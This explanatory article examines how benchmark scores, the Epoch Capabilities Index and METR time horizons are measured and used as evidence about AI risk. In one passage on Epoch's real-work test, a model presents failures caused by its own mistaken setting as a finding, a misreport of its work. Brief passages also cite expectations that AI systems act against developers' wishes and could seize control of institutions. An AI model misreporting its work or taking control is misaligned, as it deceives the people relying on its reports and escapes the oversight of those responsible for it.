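# Measures of AI Progress and Public Interest as Evidence About AI Risk

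## How a rising number becomes an argument about AI risk

Researchers, companies and governments use numbers to follow progress in artificial intelligence (AI). They score AI systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. They also estimate how long a skilled person would need for the tasks a system can finish, add up investment and computing power, and count research papers and web searches. These numbers are indicators, which people track because they think each one stands for something harder to observe. Usually that is capability, or what an AI system can do when given a task, whether or not it would do it in ordinary use.

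People cite the same numbers in arguments about AI risk, which covers large-scale harm from misuse, from malfunctions (including loss of human control) and from AI's wider effects on society. The usual argument is that AI is advancing fast, as the numbers show, so people should take its risks seriously now.

In November 2026, for example, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, released a partly redacted study of the AI company Anthropic. METR found that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, measured on an in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many benchmarks into one score. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the study, called it "the most important update we have gotten about AI risk" in a couple of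 years. A few days later, in *Crunch time is now more than ever*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) started from the same finding and called for pulling "the emergency brakes pretty much immediately".

Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, drew nearly the opposite lesson. He compared the task lengths implied by the best-known charts with figures that OpenAI and Google had published on AI work inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the charts' task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam calls the charts "badly misleading". He disputes the measurements but finds real-world AI impressive, unlike people who say the numbers show only hype.

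Many widely circulated figures come from the AI Index, a yearly report that the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI has produced since 2017 under a steering committee from universities and industry. It covers technical capabilities, research output, the economy, policy and public opinion. *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026) highlights the main findings of the latest edition. For example, corporate investment in AI more than doubled in 2025. AI agents (systems that carry out many steps on their own) solved 93% of a set of cybersecurity problems, up from 15% in 2024, but robots succeeded at only 12% of real household tasks.

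### From an indicator to a harm

For example, someone who argues from the cybersecurity figure to a harm has to establish five things, any one of which can be false while the others are true.

1. The indicator reflects capability. A system that solves the test problems can also break into networks that somebody is defending.
2. The trend will continue. Later systems will be better still, which a score of 93% cannot show by itself, because it has so little room left to rise.
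3. Greater capability creates a hazard. Attackers could do serious damage with such a system, and defenders who use the same system do not cancel the advantage.
4. Safeguards and propensities do not remove the hazard. A propensity is what a system tends to do in practice, as distinct from what it is able to do. Here either the developer's restrictions fail to stop misuse, or the system itself tends to act against its users' wishes.
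5. Harm follows. Somebody, or some system, has the access and the occasion, and nobody stops the attack in time.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with more than 100 expert contributors, makes a similar division for loss of control, meaning that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people cannot easily regain it. The three conditions are sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives the system the opportunity. The report says experts disagree about the size of this risk because they disagree about all three conditions.

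Most of the well-known indicators bear on the early part of the chain. Benchmark scores and task lengths are evidence about capability, and a long series of them is some evidence about whether the trend will continue. The same is true of laboratories' internal measurements during development, but outsiders see these late or never. Investment and computing power are inputs, so they indicate little about what a model can do today but help show whether growth can continue. Counts of research papers reflect the effort going into a field, which is a looser guide to future growth. Search interest measures public attention. It has no bearing on what the systems can do, and it matters to the chain mainly if attention leads governments or companies to tighten safeguards.

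Tests of specific dangerous skills, such as hacking, measure only the hazard. Very few of the popular charts measure propensities or safeguards. The AI Index includes one related score, for how openly the big developers disclose their models' data, risks and policies. Lynch gives the average as 40 points, down from 58 a year earlier.

Careful authors therefore bring in other evidence for the later steps. Häggström quotes Buck Shlegeris, head of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, who relies on METR's study to put the chance of superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans in every way) within a year at about one in three. Shlegeris also thinks such systems would probably seize control of human institutions, but for different reasons: developers do not seem to know how to give AIs human values, and in the preceding six months AIs had repeatedly acted in ways they knew their users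 and developers did not want. In a passage that Häggström also quotes, Cotra expects the worst outcome, humanity losing power, if the systems are "seriously misaligned", meaning that they pursue goals that conflict with people's intentions. A faster rise in a capability score does not show whether systems have such goals.

### Whether the number measures capability

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) divides a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, a well-known mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. A flaw in any connection between these parts undermines the inference from a model's score to the phenomenon. One of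 the paper's examples is an exam that uses numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, because students sit it without calculators. A model's score on it is therefore a poor guide to how the model handles large numbers.

Bean and colleagues worked with 29 expert reviewers to examine 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53% of the articles offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Kwa, West and colleagues at METR (2025) also thought the real-world meaning of benchmark scores was unclear, and proposed measuring AI by the length of the tasks it can complete. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who describes the resulting chart as "many people's first introduction" to the case that AI will matter a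 great deal.

A benchmark with poor validity can understate what an AI system can do. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) points out that a test sets only a lower bound on capability, because the testers may have failed to draw out everything the system can do. On one cybersecurity benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of a class of software flaws. Another team gave the same model better supporting software, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when it could retry. Showing that a benchmark is a bad proxy therefore does not by itself show that AI is weaker than its score suggests.

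An indicator can also go wrong through Goodhart's law, which the British economist Charles Goodhart formulated in the 1970s about monetary policy. People now usually state it as the rule that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. AI developers have strong reasons to aim at whatever the public charts record, and their training methods work best where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found that progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Laboratories had explicitly targeted both areas, and computers can check answers in both. Epoch AI warned that the acceleration might not extend to other kinds of work.

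Some evidence suggests that AI progress does not extend evenly across tasks. METR's November 2026 update included tasks that call for judgement, one of which required models to design new tests of AI systems. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A model that developers have trained hard on programming does program better, but its score becomes a worse guide to its other abilities.

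### What a doubling time implies

A quantity that doubles every *d* months multiplies by 2^(12/*d*) in a year. Bengio and colleagues give a doubling time of seven months for the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete, so the length grows by a factor of 2^(12/7), or about 3.3, each year. A doubling time of 3.6 months gives about tenfold growth a year. After two years, the slower trend has multiplied the starting value by about 11 and the faster one by about 100, which is why people argue so much over whether a trend has sped up.

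Growth rates are more reliable than levels in one respect, because an error that multiplies every measurement by the same factor doesn't affect the growth rate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data in several ways, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. The task lengths themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

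It is much less clear what the growth rate means for capability. Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI has a unit that always represents the same amount of improvement, the way a degree Celsius always represents the same difference in temperature. For example, Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that, for the AI systems he studied, going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Ability can therefore improve unevenly even when task length doubles at a steady rate.

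For her forecast, Cotra assumes that the rate of progress itself keeps doubling, which is a stronger assumption than a constant doubling time. Doubling the rate once took about a year's worth of progress. At the doubled rate, that much progress takes six months, so the next doubling should take six months, the one after that three months, and the one after that six weeks. The sum 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … never exceeds 12 months, which is why she forecasts "within a year". She calls the extrapolation naive and expects some ceiling on software efficiency to stop it, though she thinks that ceiling is very far away.

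Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, objects to an earlier step in this kind of reasoning. Responding to a chart of how much of Anthropic's work AI now does, he argues that handing tasks to AI is different from automating a whole process, and that neither guarantees faster progress, let alone self-reinforcing progress. He cites software engineering, where AI came to write nearly all the code at many companies but products shipped only moderately faster. His objection applies more strongly to counts of automated work than to METR's study, which looked at how fast the models were improving. Outsiders cannot take that study's analysis much further, because the published version omits most of the evidence that the METR team found most informative.

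### How far a rising chart should move a belief

Suppose the chart is accurate. It should then strengthen a person's belief that AI risk is high only to the extent that the chart would be more likely in a high-risk world than in a low-risk one.

Here is an example with purely illustrative numbers. Someone starts with a 10% belief that risk is high. If it is high, a steep rise in the indicator would appear with probability 0.9. If it is low, the rise would still appear with probability 0.6, since AI can become very capable and remain manageable. (Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor expect something like this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, where they class AI with electricity and the internet: transformative, and still normal.) Now imagine 1,000 worlds. Risk is high in 100 of them, and 90 of those have the steep rise. Risk is low in 900, and 540 of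 those have it too. An observer who sees the rise could be in any of 630 worlds, of which 90 are high-risk:

0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) = 0.09 / 0.63 ≈ 0.14

Seeing the number rise moves the first observer's belief in high risk from 10% to about 14%. Someone who started at 50% would end at 60%, so two people can look at the same chart, update correctly and still disagree about as much as before. The first observer would have learned more from a flat line, which appears in only 10 of the high-risk worlds and 360 of the low-risk ones. It would have cut the 10% belief to under 3%.

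Three independent indicators, each as strong as this one, would raise the belief from 10% to 27%. Benchmark scores, task lengths and investment would raise it less because they are linked. Money buys computing power and computing power raises scores, so an observer who has seen one rise already half expects the others to. To get from 10% to 50%, the observer needs evidence nine times as likely in a high-risk world as in a low-risk one. A world with well-controlled AI should produce few incidents of the kind Shlegeris mentions, in which systems knowingly act against their developers' wishes. Such incidents may therefore come closer to that ratio than another capability chart does, though how much closer is a matter of judgement.

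### High risk and little time

People who cite fast progress often conflate the conclusion that the risk is high with the conclusion that there is little time to find out whether it is. Fast progress supports the second conclusion much more directly.

Suppose some worrying ability will appear once an indicator has doubled four more times (again an invented number). If each doubling takes seven months, the ability is 28 months away, and if each takes 3.6 months, it is about 14 months away. The calculation is the same whether the ability proves catastrophic or easy to contain. Barnett and Thiergart describe how several AI companies' safety policies rely on testers noticing a milder "precursor" ability before the dangerous one arrives, which is supposed to give the company time to react. They doubt that precursors reliably come first. Even when they do, the same gap in capability gives the company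 less time if progress speeds up.

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Capabilities improve from month to month, but evidence about harms takes longer to collect, and major laws typically take years. A government that acts early may lock in rules that do not work, but waiting for proof may leave people exposed. Stanford HAI's *Introducing the 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) also emphasizes a widening gap between the speed of AI and people's ability "to measure and manage it". In Olson's *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* (2026), AI pioneers similarly warned of an "intelligence explosion" that the world is not ready for.

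Someone who thinks there is only a 14% chance that the risk is high can accept all of this and still want the investigation to start at once. But the case for hurrying depends on the indicator being valid and the trend continuing, so if Naam is right about the charts, there is more time than they imply.

The two conclusions are linked in one way, because a developer with less time has less chance to get safeguards working. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) suspects that most disagreement about the level of risk is disagreement about speed. She thinks many people who are not very worried expect human-level AI soon but expect it to transform the physical world slowly. Her measure of how fast that transformation happens is how many years' worth of discoveries in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics would fit into one calendar year, which neither benchmark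 scores nor investment totals measure.

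## Benchmark scores

Most charts of AI capability use benchmark scores. Two well-known benchmarks, one of exam questions and one of programming problems, show how quickly these scores can rise and why people argue about what the rise means.

Humanity's Last Exam contains 2,500 hard questions from more than a hundred academic subjects. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI collected the questions from specialists and rejected those that leading models of the time could answer. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., January 2025), the paper that introduced the benchmark, reported a best score of 8% on the full set. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2.

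The models of early 2025 answered without tools, whereas Fable 5.2 had them, which usually means that a model can search the web and run code. Some unknown part of the 66-point rise therefore comes from the tools. The first score was also low by design, because models do badly on a test that leaves out the questions they can answer, however much else they know.

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. The AI system has to change a project's code, and automatic tests check whether the change fixes the problem. According to the AI Index for 2026, the best score rose from 60% to nearly 100% in a year. Tech Jack Solutions (2026) lists 95.5% for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June.

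By then OpenAI had stopped using SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026 it said the benchmark had lost its value. According to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark, OpenAI's reasons were that models had seen some of the problems in training and that many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions.

These two faults make each other worse. Suppose a test looks for a function name that the problem description never mentions. A good programmer who is new to the project will probably fail it, but a model that remembers the original fix can pass. So when scores are close to 100%, a gain of a few points may reflect better memory instead of better programming. The benchmark was also saturated, meaning the best systems scored too high for it to distinguish between them.

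Fable 5 scored 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro and 29.3% on FrontierCode Diamond, two other programming tests, so any estimate of what percentage of programming it has mastered depends on the test used.

### Points, errors and the Y-axis problem

A benchmark score given as a percentage cannot go above 100, so its curve has to flatten eventually, even if the systems keep improving at the same pace. Small gains near the top can also matter a lot. A rise from 90% to 95% halves the errors, from 10 in every 100 questions to 5, while a rise from 50% to 55% removes only a tenth of the errors.

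Which of these descriptions is more useful depends on what people want the system for. If a job has 50 steps that must all go right, and a mistake in one step does not affect the others, a system that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes about one job in 200. At 95%, it finishes about one in 13.

The choice of scale can also create or hide an acceleration. Suppose one company's models score 80%, 90% and 96% in successive years. It is correct to say that progress slowed, because the gain fell from 10 points to 6, and also correct to say that it sped up, because the error rate fell by a factor of 2 and then by a factor of 2.5.

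A typical benchmark score is the share of a varied set of tasks that a model completes. If the designers happen to include many tasks of about the same difficulty, a small improvement in a model can raise its score sharply, while a large improvement barely raises it at levels of difficulty with few tasks. Some critics call this the Y-axis problem, after the vertical axis on which scores are usually plotted.

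FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems, had 300 problems in its original three tiers, so a gain of 20 percentage points means a model has solved 60 more problems. The model may have become better at mathematics in general, or it may have learned one technique that solves 60 similar problems. A chart of the scores would look the same in both cases. The critics conclude that such scores can roughly rank models and record milestones. They don't think anyone should use the scores to infer that progress is speeding up or slowing down, to claim that AI is "halfway to human level", or to predict future progress.

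They propose natural units as a remedy, meaning quantities people already understand outside the test. One example is METR's time horizon, measured in hours and minutes of human work. Others are the money an AI agent earns and the time people save when they work with AI. These are harder to collect than test scores, and some lag behind the technology. Lewis's objection still applies, because equal steps in hours or dollars need not be equal steps in ability.

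### Contamination, answer keys and easy grading

A better scale would not help if the scores were wrong. One common cause of wrong scores is contamination, where test material gets into a model's training data. This can happen without anyone meaning to cheat, because developers train models on text from the web, and researchers tend to publish their benchmarks there so that others can repeat the work. The model may then recall an answer that it could not have worked out.

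Testers can check for this with newer material. Epoch AI had models play Slay the Spire, a strategy video game released nearly a decade ago. Because the models' training data includes a lot about that game, the researchers also tested them on the sequel, released in 2026. At the hardest setting, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won 17% of its runs in the original and 35% in the sequel (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The sequel's hardest setting is easier, so the two rates are not directly comparable. Still, Astra can't have relied only on training data about the original.

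Faulty answer keys also distort scores. If 4 of the 100 official answers to a test are wrong, a system that gets everything right will score 96%. On that test, going from 90% to 95% would cut the real errors from 6 to 1. A score of 99% would be a warning sign, because the system would have to be reproducing mistakes in the key. Epoch AI now reviews other people's benchmarks. Of the eight that Mantell and Stewart mention, it passed one, judged three flawed, and could not reach a verdict on the other four because they came with too little information.

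Benchmark tasks are also a biased selection. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) points out that benchmarks often contain only tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models for the test, much as schools prepare students for university entrance exams. Developers can train models best on tasks that are easy to grade, so benchmarks probably contain too many of the tasks on which AI improves fastest.

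Such faults also matter outside research, because benchmark results are one of the criteria in the EU's AI Act for deciding which general-purpose models pose a systemic risk. In *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) present BenchRisk, a system for rating how far people can rely on a benchmark for real decisions. To build it, they reviewed the public documentation of 26 popular benchmarks, found 57 ways a benchmark can lead its users to a wrong or unsupported conclusion, and listed 196 countermeasures.

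BenchRisk assigns each way a benchmark can fail a severity between 0 and 1 and a starting likelihood of 1, the worst case. The risk is the severity times the likelihood, and a benchmark gets points for each countermeasure that lowers it. For example, developers who can run a test as often as they like can tune their models to it, a failure with a severity of 0.8. The makers of AILuminate, a safety benchmark, restrict such runs. McGregor and colleagues judged that this cuts the likelihood by 70%, so the risk falls from 0.8 to 0.24 and AILuminate gets 0.56 points. WinoGrande, a language test without that restriction, gets no points for this failure.

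They then converted the points to a scale from 0 to 100 on each of five dimensions: longevity, correctness, comprehensiveness, consistency and intelligibility. All 26 benchmarks had significant risk on at least one dimension. Most scored badly on longevity, which is whether a benchmark stays reliable over time. Humanity's Last Exam averaged 40 across the five dimensions and scored 11 for longevity. The visual puzzle test ARC-AGI scored 52 for longevity in its private version and 9 in its public one. Keeping a benchmark private clearly helps its longevity, but it also stops other researchers from repeating the work, and academic conferences encourage authors to publish their data.

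BenchRisk also has weaknesses. Its severities and likelihoods are expert judgements, and when five of the paper's authors separately rated the same benchmark, all five agreed on only 117 of the 196 countermeasures. One of the authors also helped to make AILuminate, which ranked first. A low rating means that a benchmark lacks protections, but its published scores may still be right.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

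Because good benchmarks eventually saturate, no single one can track AI progress over many years. Epoch AI therefore built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks (41, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*) into one scale. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists Humanity's Last Exam and METR's time horizons among them, so the index is not independent of those two measures.

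The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each model a capability, *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *α*. The score that a model should get on a benchmark is then

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

When a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The slope determines how fast the score changes around that point. ARC-AGI, for instance, has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. Here is roughly what the formula gives for a series of models, each of them 5 index points better than the last:

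| Model's ECI | Expected score on ARC-AGI | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 4% | |
| 135 | 10% | 6 |
| 140 | 25% | 15 |
| 145 | 48% | 23 |
| 150 | 72% | 24 |
| 155 | 88% | 16 |
| 160 | 96% | 8 |
| 165 | 98% | 2 |

On a chart, ARC-AGI scores would seem to take off and then stall, although the models improved by the same amount each time. WeirdML, another benchmark in the index, has the same difficulty but a slope of only 0.08, so a model must gain about 35 index points to go from 20% to 80%, compared with about 13 on ARC-AGI.

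In an invented example of the joining, an easy test and a hard test both have a slope of 0.1. Model A scores 80% on the easy test and 10% on the hard one. By the formula, A is about 14 points above the easy test's difficulty and 22 points below the hard test's, so the hard test is about 36 points harder. Model B takes only the hard test and scores 50%, so its capability equals that test's difficulty, about 22 points above A's. The formula also predicts that B would score about 97% on the easy test, so there is little reason to run B on it.

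With real data the scores don't fit together so neatly, and Epoch AI estimates everything at once:

1. It rescales the results so that random guessing counts as zero, and includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. Scores close to 0 or 100 reveal little about how good a model is.
2. It estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by a Bayesian method, which produces a range of plausible values for each. The calculation allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others.
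3. It fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and publishes the average of each model's range, along with an interval that should contain the true value with 90% probability.

An index score means little by itself, but it is easier to interpret when compared with the two fixed points. Mantell and Stewart report that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared the top score of 169 in October 2026. That is 19 points above GPT-5, a gap nearly as large as the one between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

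### Whether the index shows an acceleration

The index is better than a single benchmark for studying acceleration because it has no ceiling at 100 and Epoch AI calculates it without using release dates. The paper behind it, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), presents detecting sudden accelerations as one of the method's main uses, since some researchers expect AI to speed up its own development. The paper's test looks for a single moment at which the pace changes. In a shorter article with the same title, Epoch AI acknowledges that a real acceleration might be more gradual and would require other methods to detect.

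A rough calculation from the published scores shows no obvious change of pace. The first 20 points took about 14 months, from the first release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 to that of GPT-5 in August 2025. The next 19 points, up to October 2026, took about as long. But this calculation uses only three dates, and the scores change as new results come in. Another Epoch AI article, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives Astra a score of 166, which would shrink the second gain from 19 points to 16. METR found that Anthropic's models improved twice as fast in the latest year, but that finding covers one company and uses an in-house version of the index, so it does not contradict the public scores.

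Any such result also depends on the formula, which by convention treats equal steps on the index as equal improvements. Stretching the top of the scale and compressing the bottom would keep the models in the same order but make a steady trend look like an acceleration. The index therefore removes the ceiling but only partly solves the Y-axis problem.

The index's other big assumption is that one number can describe a model's ability. Lee gives Astra a record 170 on a mathematics version of the index, but 164 on the software engineering version, below Fable 5.1's 167. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index with human* tries to add people to the scale. The post replaces the single scale with four separate abilities because some tests are trivial for humans and hard for AI, so they have no single difficulty that holds for both.

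The index also shares its benchmarks' flaws. If contamination or training for the test raises scores on many of them, the index rises too. Adding benchmarks helps only if their flaws differ. Twenty tests that favour the same easily graded tasks may provide no more evidence than three independent ones.

### A test on Epoch's own work

Epoch AI has also tried to find out how its index relates to ordinary office work by giving AI models its own staff's jobs. In November 2026 it tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two at the top of the index. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong found that none of the six met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

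In an October round, an earlier set of six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model received about as much background as a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help. Epoch AI then marked the work against the same list of requirements it would apply to a person's.

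Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. Hong and colleagues stress that this is still a fail, because Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back every piece of the models' work if an employee had handed it in. The requirements the models met may also have been the easy ones, so the score doesn't mean that they are 65% of the way to automating the job.

The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that needs judgement. In one task, Astra had to run a small experiment on other AI models. It set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer, and then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style to work from, but it produced a chart too crowded to read easily.

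The test covers 11 tasks at one small organisation, and other employers might set a lower standard. It also has a pass threshold, so a model can improve a great deal and still fail. That may help to explain why benchmark scores have risen faster than AI's effect on the economy. Somebody has to find and correct the mistakes in work that is two-thirds right, and most of the saving comes once that is no longer necessary. Epoch AI had already removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right first time, and the organisation now partly automates that step.

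### Why flawed benchmarks are still useful

Defenders of benchmarks accept many of these criticisms but argue that a flawed test can still put models in the right order. Four mistakes in an answer key, for example, lower every good model's score by about the same four points. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* compares how 17 benchmarks rank models, using a measure that is 1 when two benchmarks give the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. The median was 0.73, and it was still 0.68 for benchmarks from different categories, which test different kinds of skill.

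That is strong agreement for tests with such different content, and it would be hard to explain if the scores were mostly noise. It is less helpful for comparing the best models, because tests easily agree on a set that contains both weak and strong models, while the leaders are often only a few points apart. Contamination can also change the order, since one developer's training data may contain the test and another's may not. Even from a correct ranking, an employer, or a government worried about misuse, cannot learn whether the top model is good enough for a particular task. In October, Astra shared first place on the index and Fable 5.1 was three points behind. That ranking was about right, but both models still failed Epoch AI's tasks.

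The other reply is that saturation is informative. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, argues in *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* that even a benchmark that models have fully solved by its release date is useful, because it replaces a vague impression of progress with a definite result. His example is GPQA, a set of difficult science questions from late 2023, which lasted about two years. His colleague Tom Adamczewski meant MirrorCode to be very hard, but models could already do many of the early tasks before he had finished the benchmark. In each task, an AI system has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its code. One program that models rebuilt had about 16,000 lines, and he guesses the task would take an experienced engineer several weeks without AI.

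Models have also reached near-perfect scores on other tests that their designers meant to be hard. GPT-6 Astra scores 98% on the most difficult tier of FrontierMath, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on the cybersecurity test ExploitBench, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. These scores don't measure the probability of harm, but together they make it hard to argue that progress has been slow. When specialists repeatedly choose tasks they expect to stay hard and models master them within months, the specialists have underestimated the pace of progress.

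Part of this speed comes from benchmark design. People usually design benchmarks to be just beyond what current models can do, so the next generation doesn't have far to go. A steep benchmark, where scores rise more per index point, also saturates faster than a shallow one. If the best models gain 16 index points a year, roughly their recent pace, scores go from 20% to 80% in about 10 months on a test like ARC-AGI and in more than two years on one like WeirdML. The number of saturated benchmarks therefore exaggerates how fast AI is improving, though none would saturate without some progress.

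A more serious objection is that the saturated benchmarks are mostly the easily graded ones. The Remote Labor Index avoids this problem by using real freelance projects, from architecture to animation, and having people judge whether a paying client would accept the result. When it came out, the best AI agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, about six times as much. Some of the increase came from better supporting software for the newer models. AI still fails most of these projects, but its success rate is rising quickly on work that wasn't chosen for being easy to grade.

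## The length of tasks AI can complete

METR's time horizon is the best-known attempt to replace percentage scores with a unit people already understand. It is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, at which METR predicts an AI system will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. When Kwa and colleagues introduced the measure in March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the strongest models at the time, had a 50% horizon of around 50 minutes.

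Fithian and his co-author Drew Nguyen write that METR's chart of time horizons against release dates helped prompt calls for a slowdown in AI development, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders. They also mention a comparison with the Keeling Curve, the record of rising carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. The comparison is imperfect because instruments measure carbon dioxide directly, whereas a time horizon is a statistical estimate that depends on which tasks METR chose, whom it timed and what curve it fitted.

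### How METR measures a horizon

METR first times people on a set of tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In the version it used for most of 2026, the tasks ranged in length from about a second to less than 30 hours. Each task has written instructions and a program that checks the result. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the people are professionals with about five years' experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI systems, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can.

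The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times people took in successful attempts, which limits the effect of one very slow person. If three people take one, two and four hours, the geometric mean is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, or two hours. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable times and used an expert's estimate instead.

AI agents then attempt the same tasks, typically six to eight times each, and METR scores each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR ignores how long the agent takes, though agents are usually several times faster than people.

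For each model, METR fits a curve that predicts success from the length of the task:

success = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

In this formula *t* is the task's length for people and log is the natural logarithm. The other two numbers describe the model. When *t* equals *h*, the expression in brackets is zero and the predicted success rate is 50%, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The slope, *β*, determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Setting success to 80% and solving for *t* gives

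80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

where 1/4 is the ratio of failures to successes at that rate. Take *h* = 12 hours and *β* = 0.6, which is close to what METR found for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. The 80% horizon is then 12 × (1/4)^(1/0.6), or about 1.2 hours. The same curve gives these success rates at other lengths:

| Length of task for a person | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 91% |
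| 1 hour | 82% |
| 3 hours | 70% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 48 hours | 30% |

The curve is shallow, so the horizon depends heavily on the chosen success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) found 80% horizons about five times shorter than 50% horizons, and in this example the 80% horizon is ten times shorter. At 99%, the formula gives a horizon of about 20 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

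A 12-hour horizon describes how hard a task the agent can do, not how long it works unsupervised. The agent may finish such a task in two hours. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, rather than as one long task, because a thousand people could divide them up. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals a new fault.

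The 50% success rate is also an average over tasks that differ a lot. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So an employer can't assume that a given two-hour job has an even chance of success, or that trying again will help.

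The human times come from people new to the project, like a freelancer or recent hire. People who already know the code would usually finish sooner, so an eight-hour horizon corresponds to less than a day of their work.

### How fast horizons have grown

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* revised the measurements. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed another 53, often because the instructions were confusing or the scoring was faulty. The total rose from 170 to 228, and the number of tasks of eight hours or more went from 14 to 31.

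METR re-estimated 14 of its 33 models on the new tasks. The doubling time depends on both the set of tasks and the starting year:

| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, version 1.1 | Growth per year, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

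Some of the faster growth comes from the new tasks and not from the models. On version 1.1, the estimate for one release of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214. Lower estimates for older models and higher ones for recent models make the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

The acceleration over time is better supported because it appears with both sets of tasks. Horizons grew faster after 2023 than over the whole period, and faster still after 2024. But the later periods contain fewer models, so their growth rates are less certain.

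By spring 2026 the best models were too capable for version 1.1 to measure well, and METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. On 20 November it published an update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title includes the words "are getting harder to measure". The update has new tasks, some of which METR estimates would take people far longer than any in the original set.

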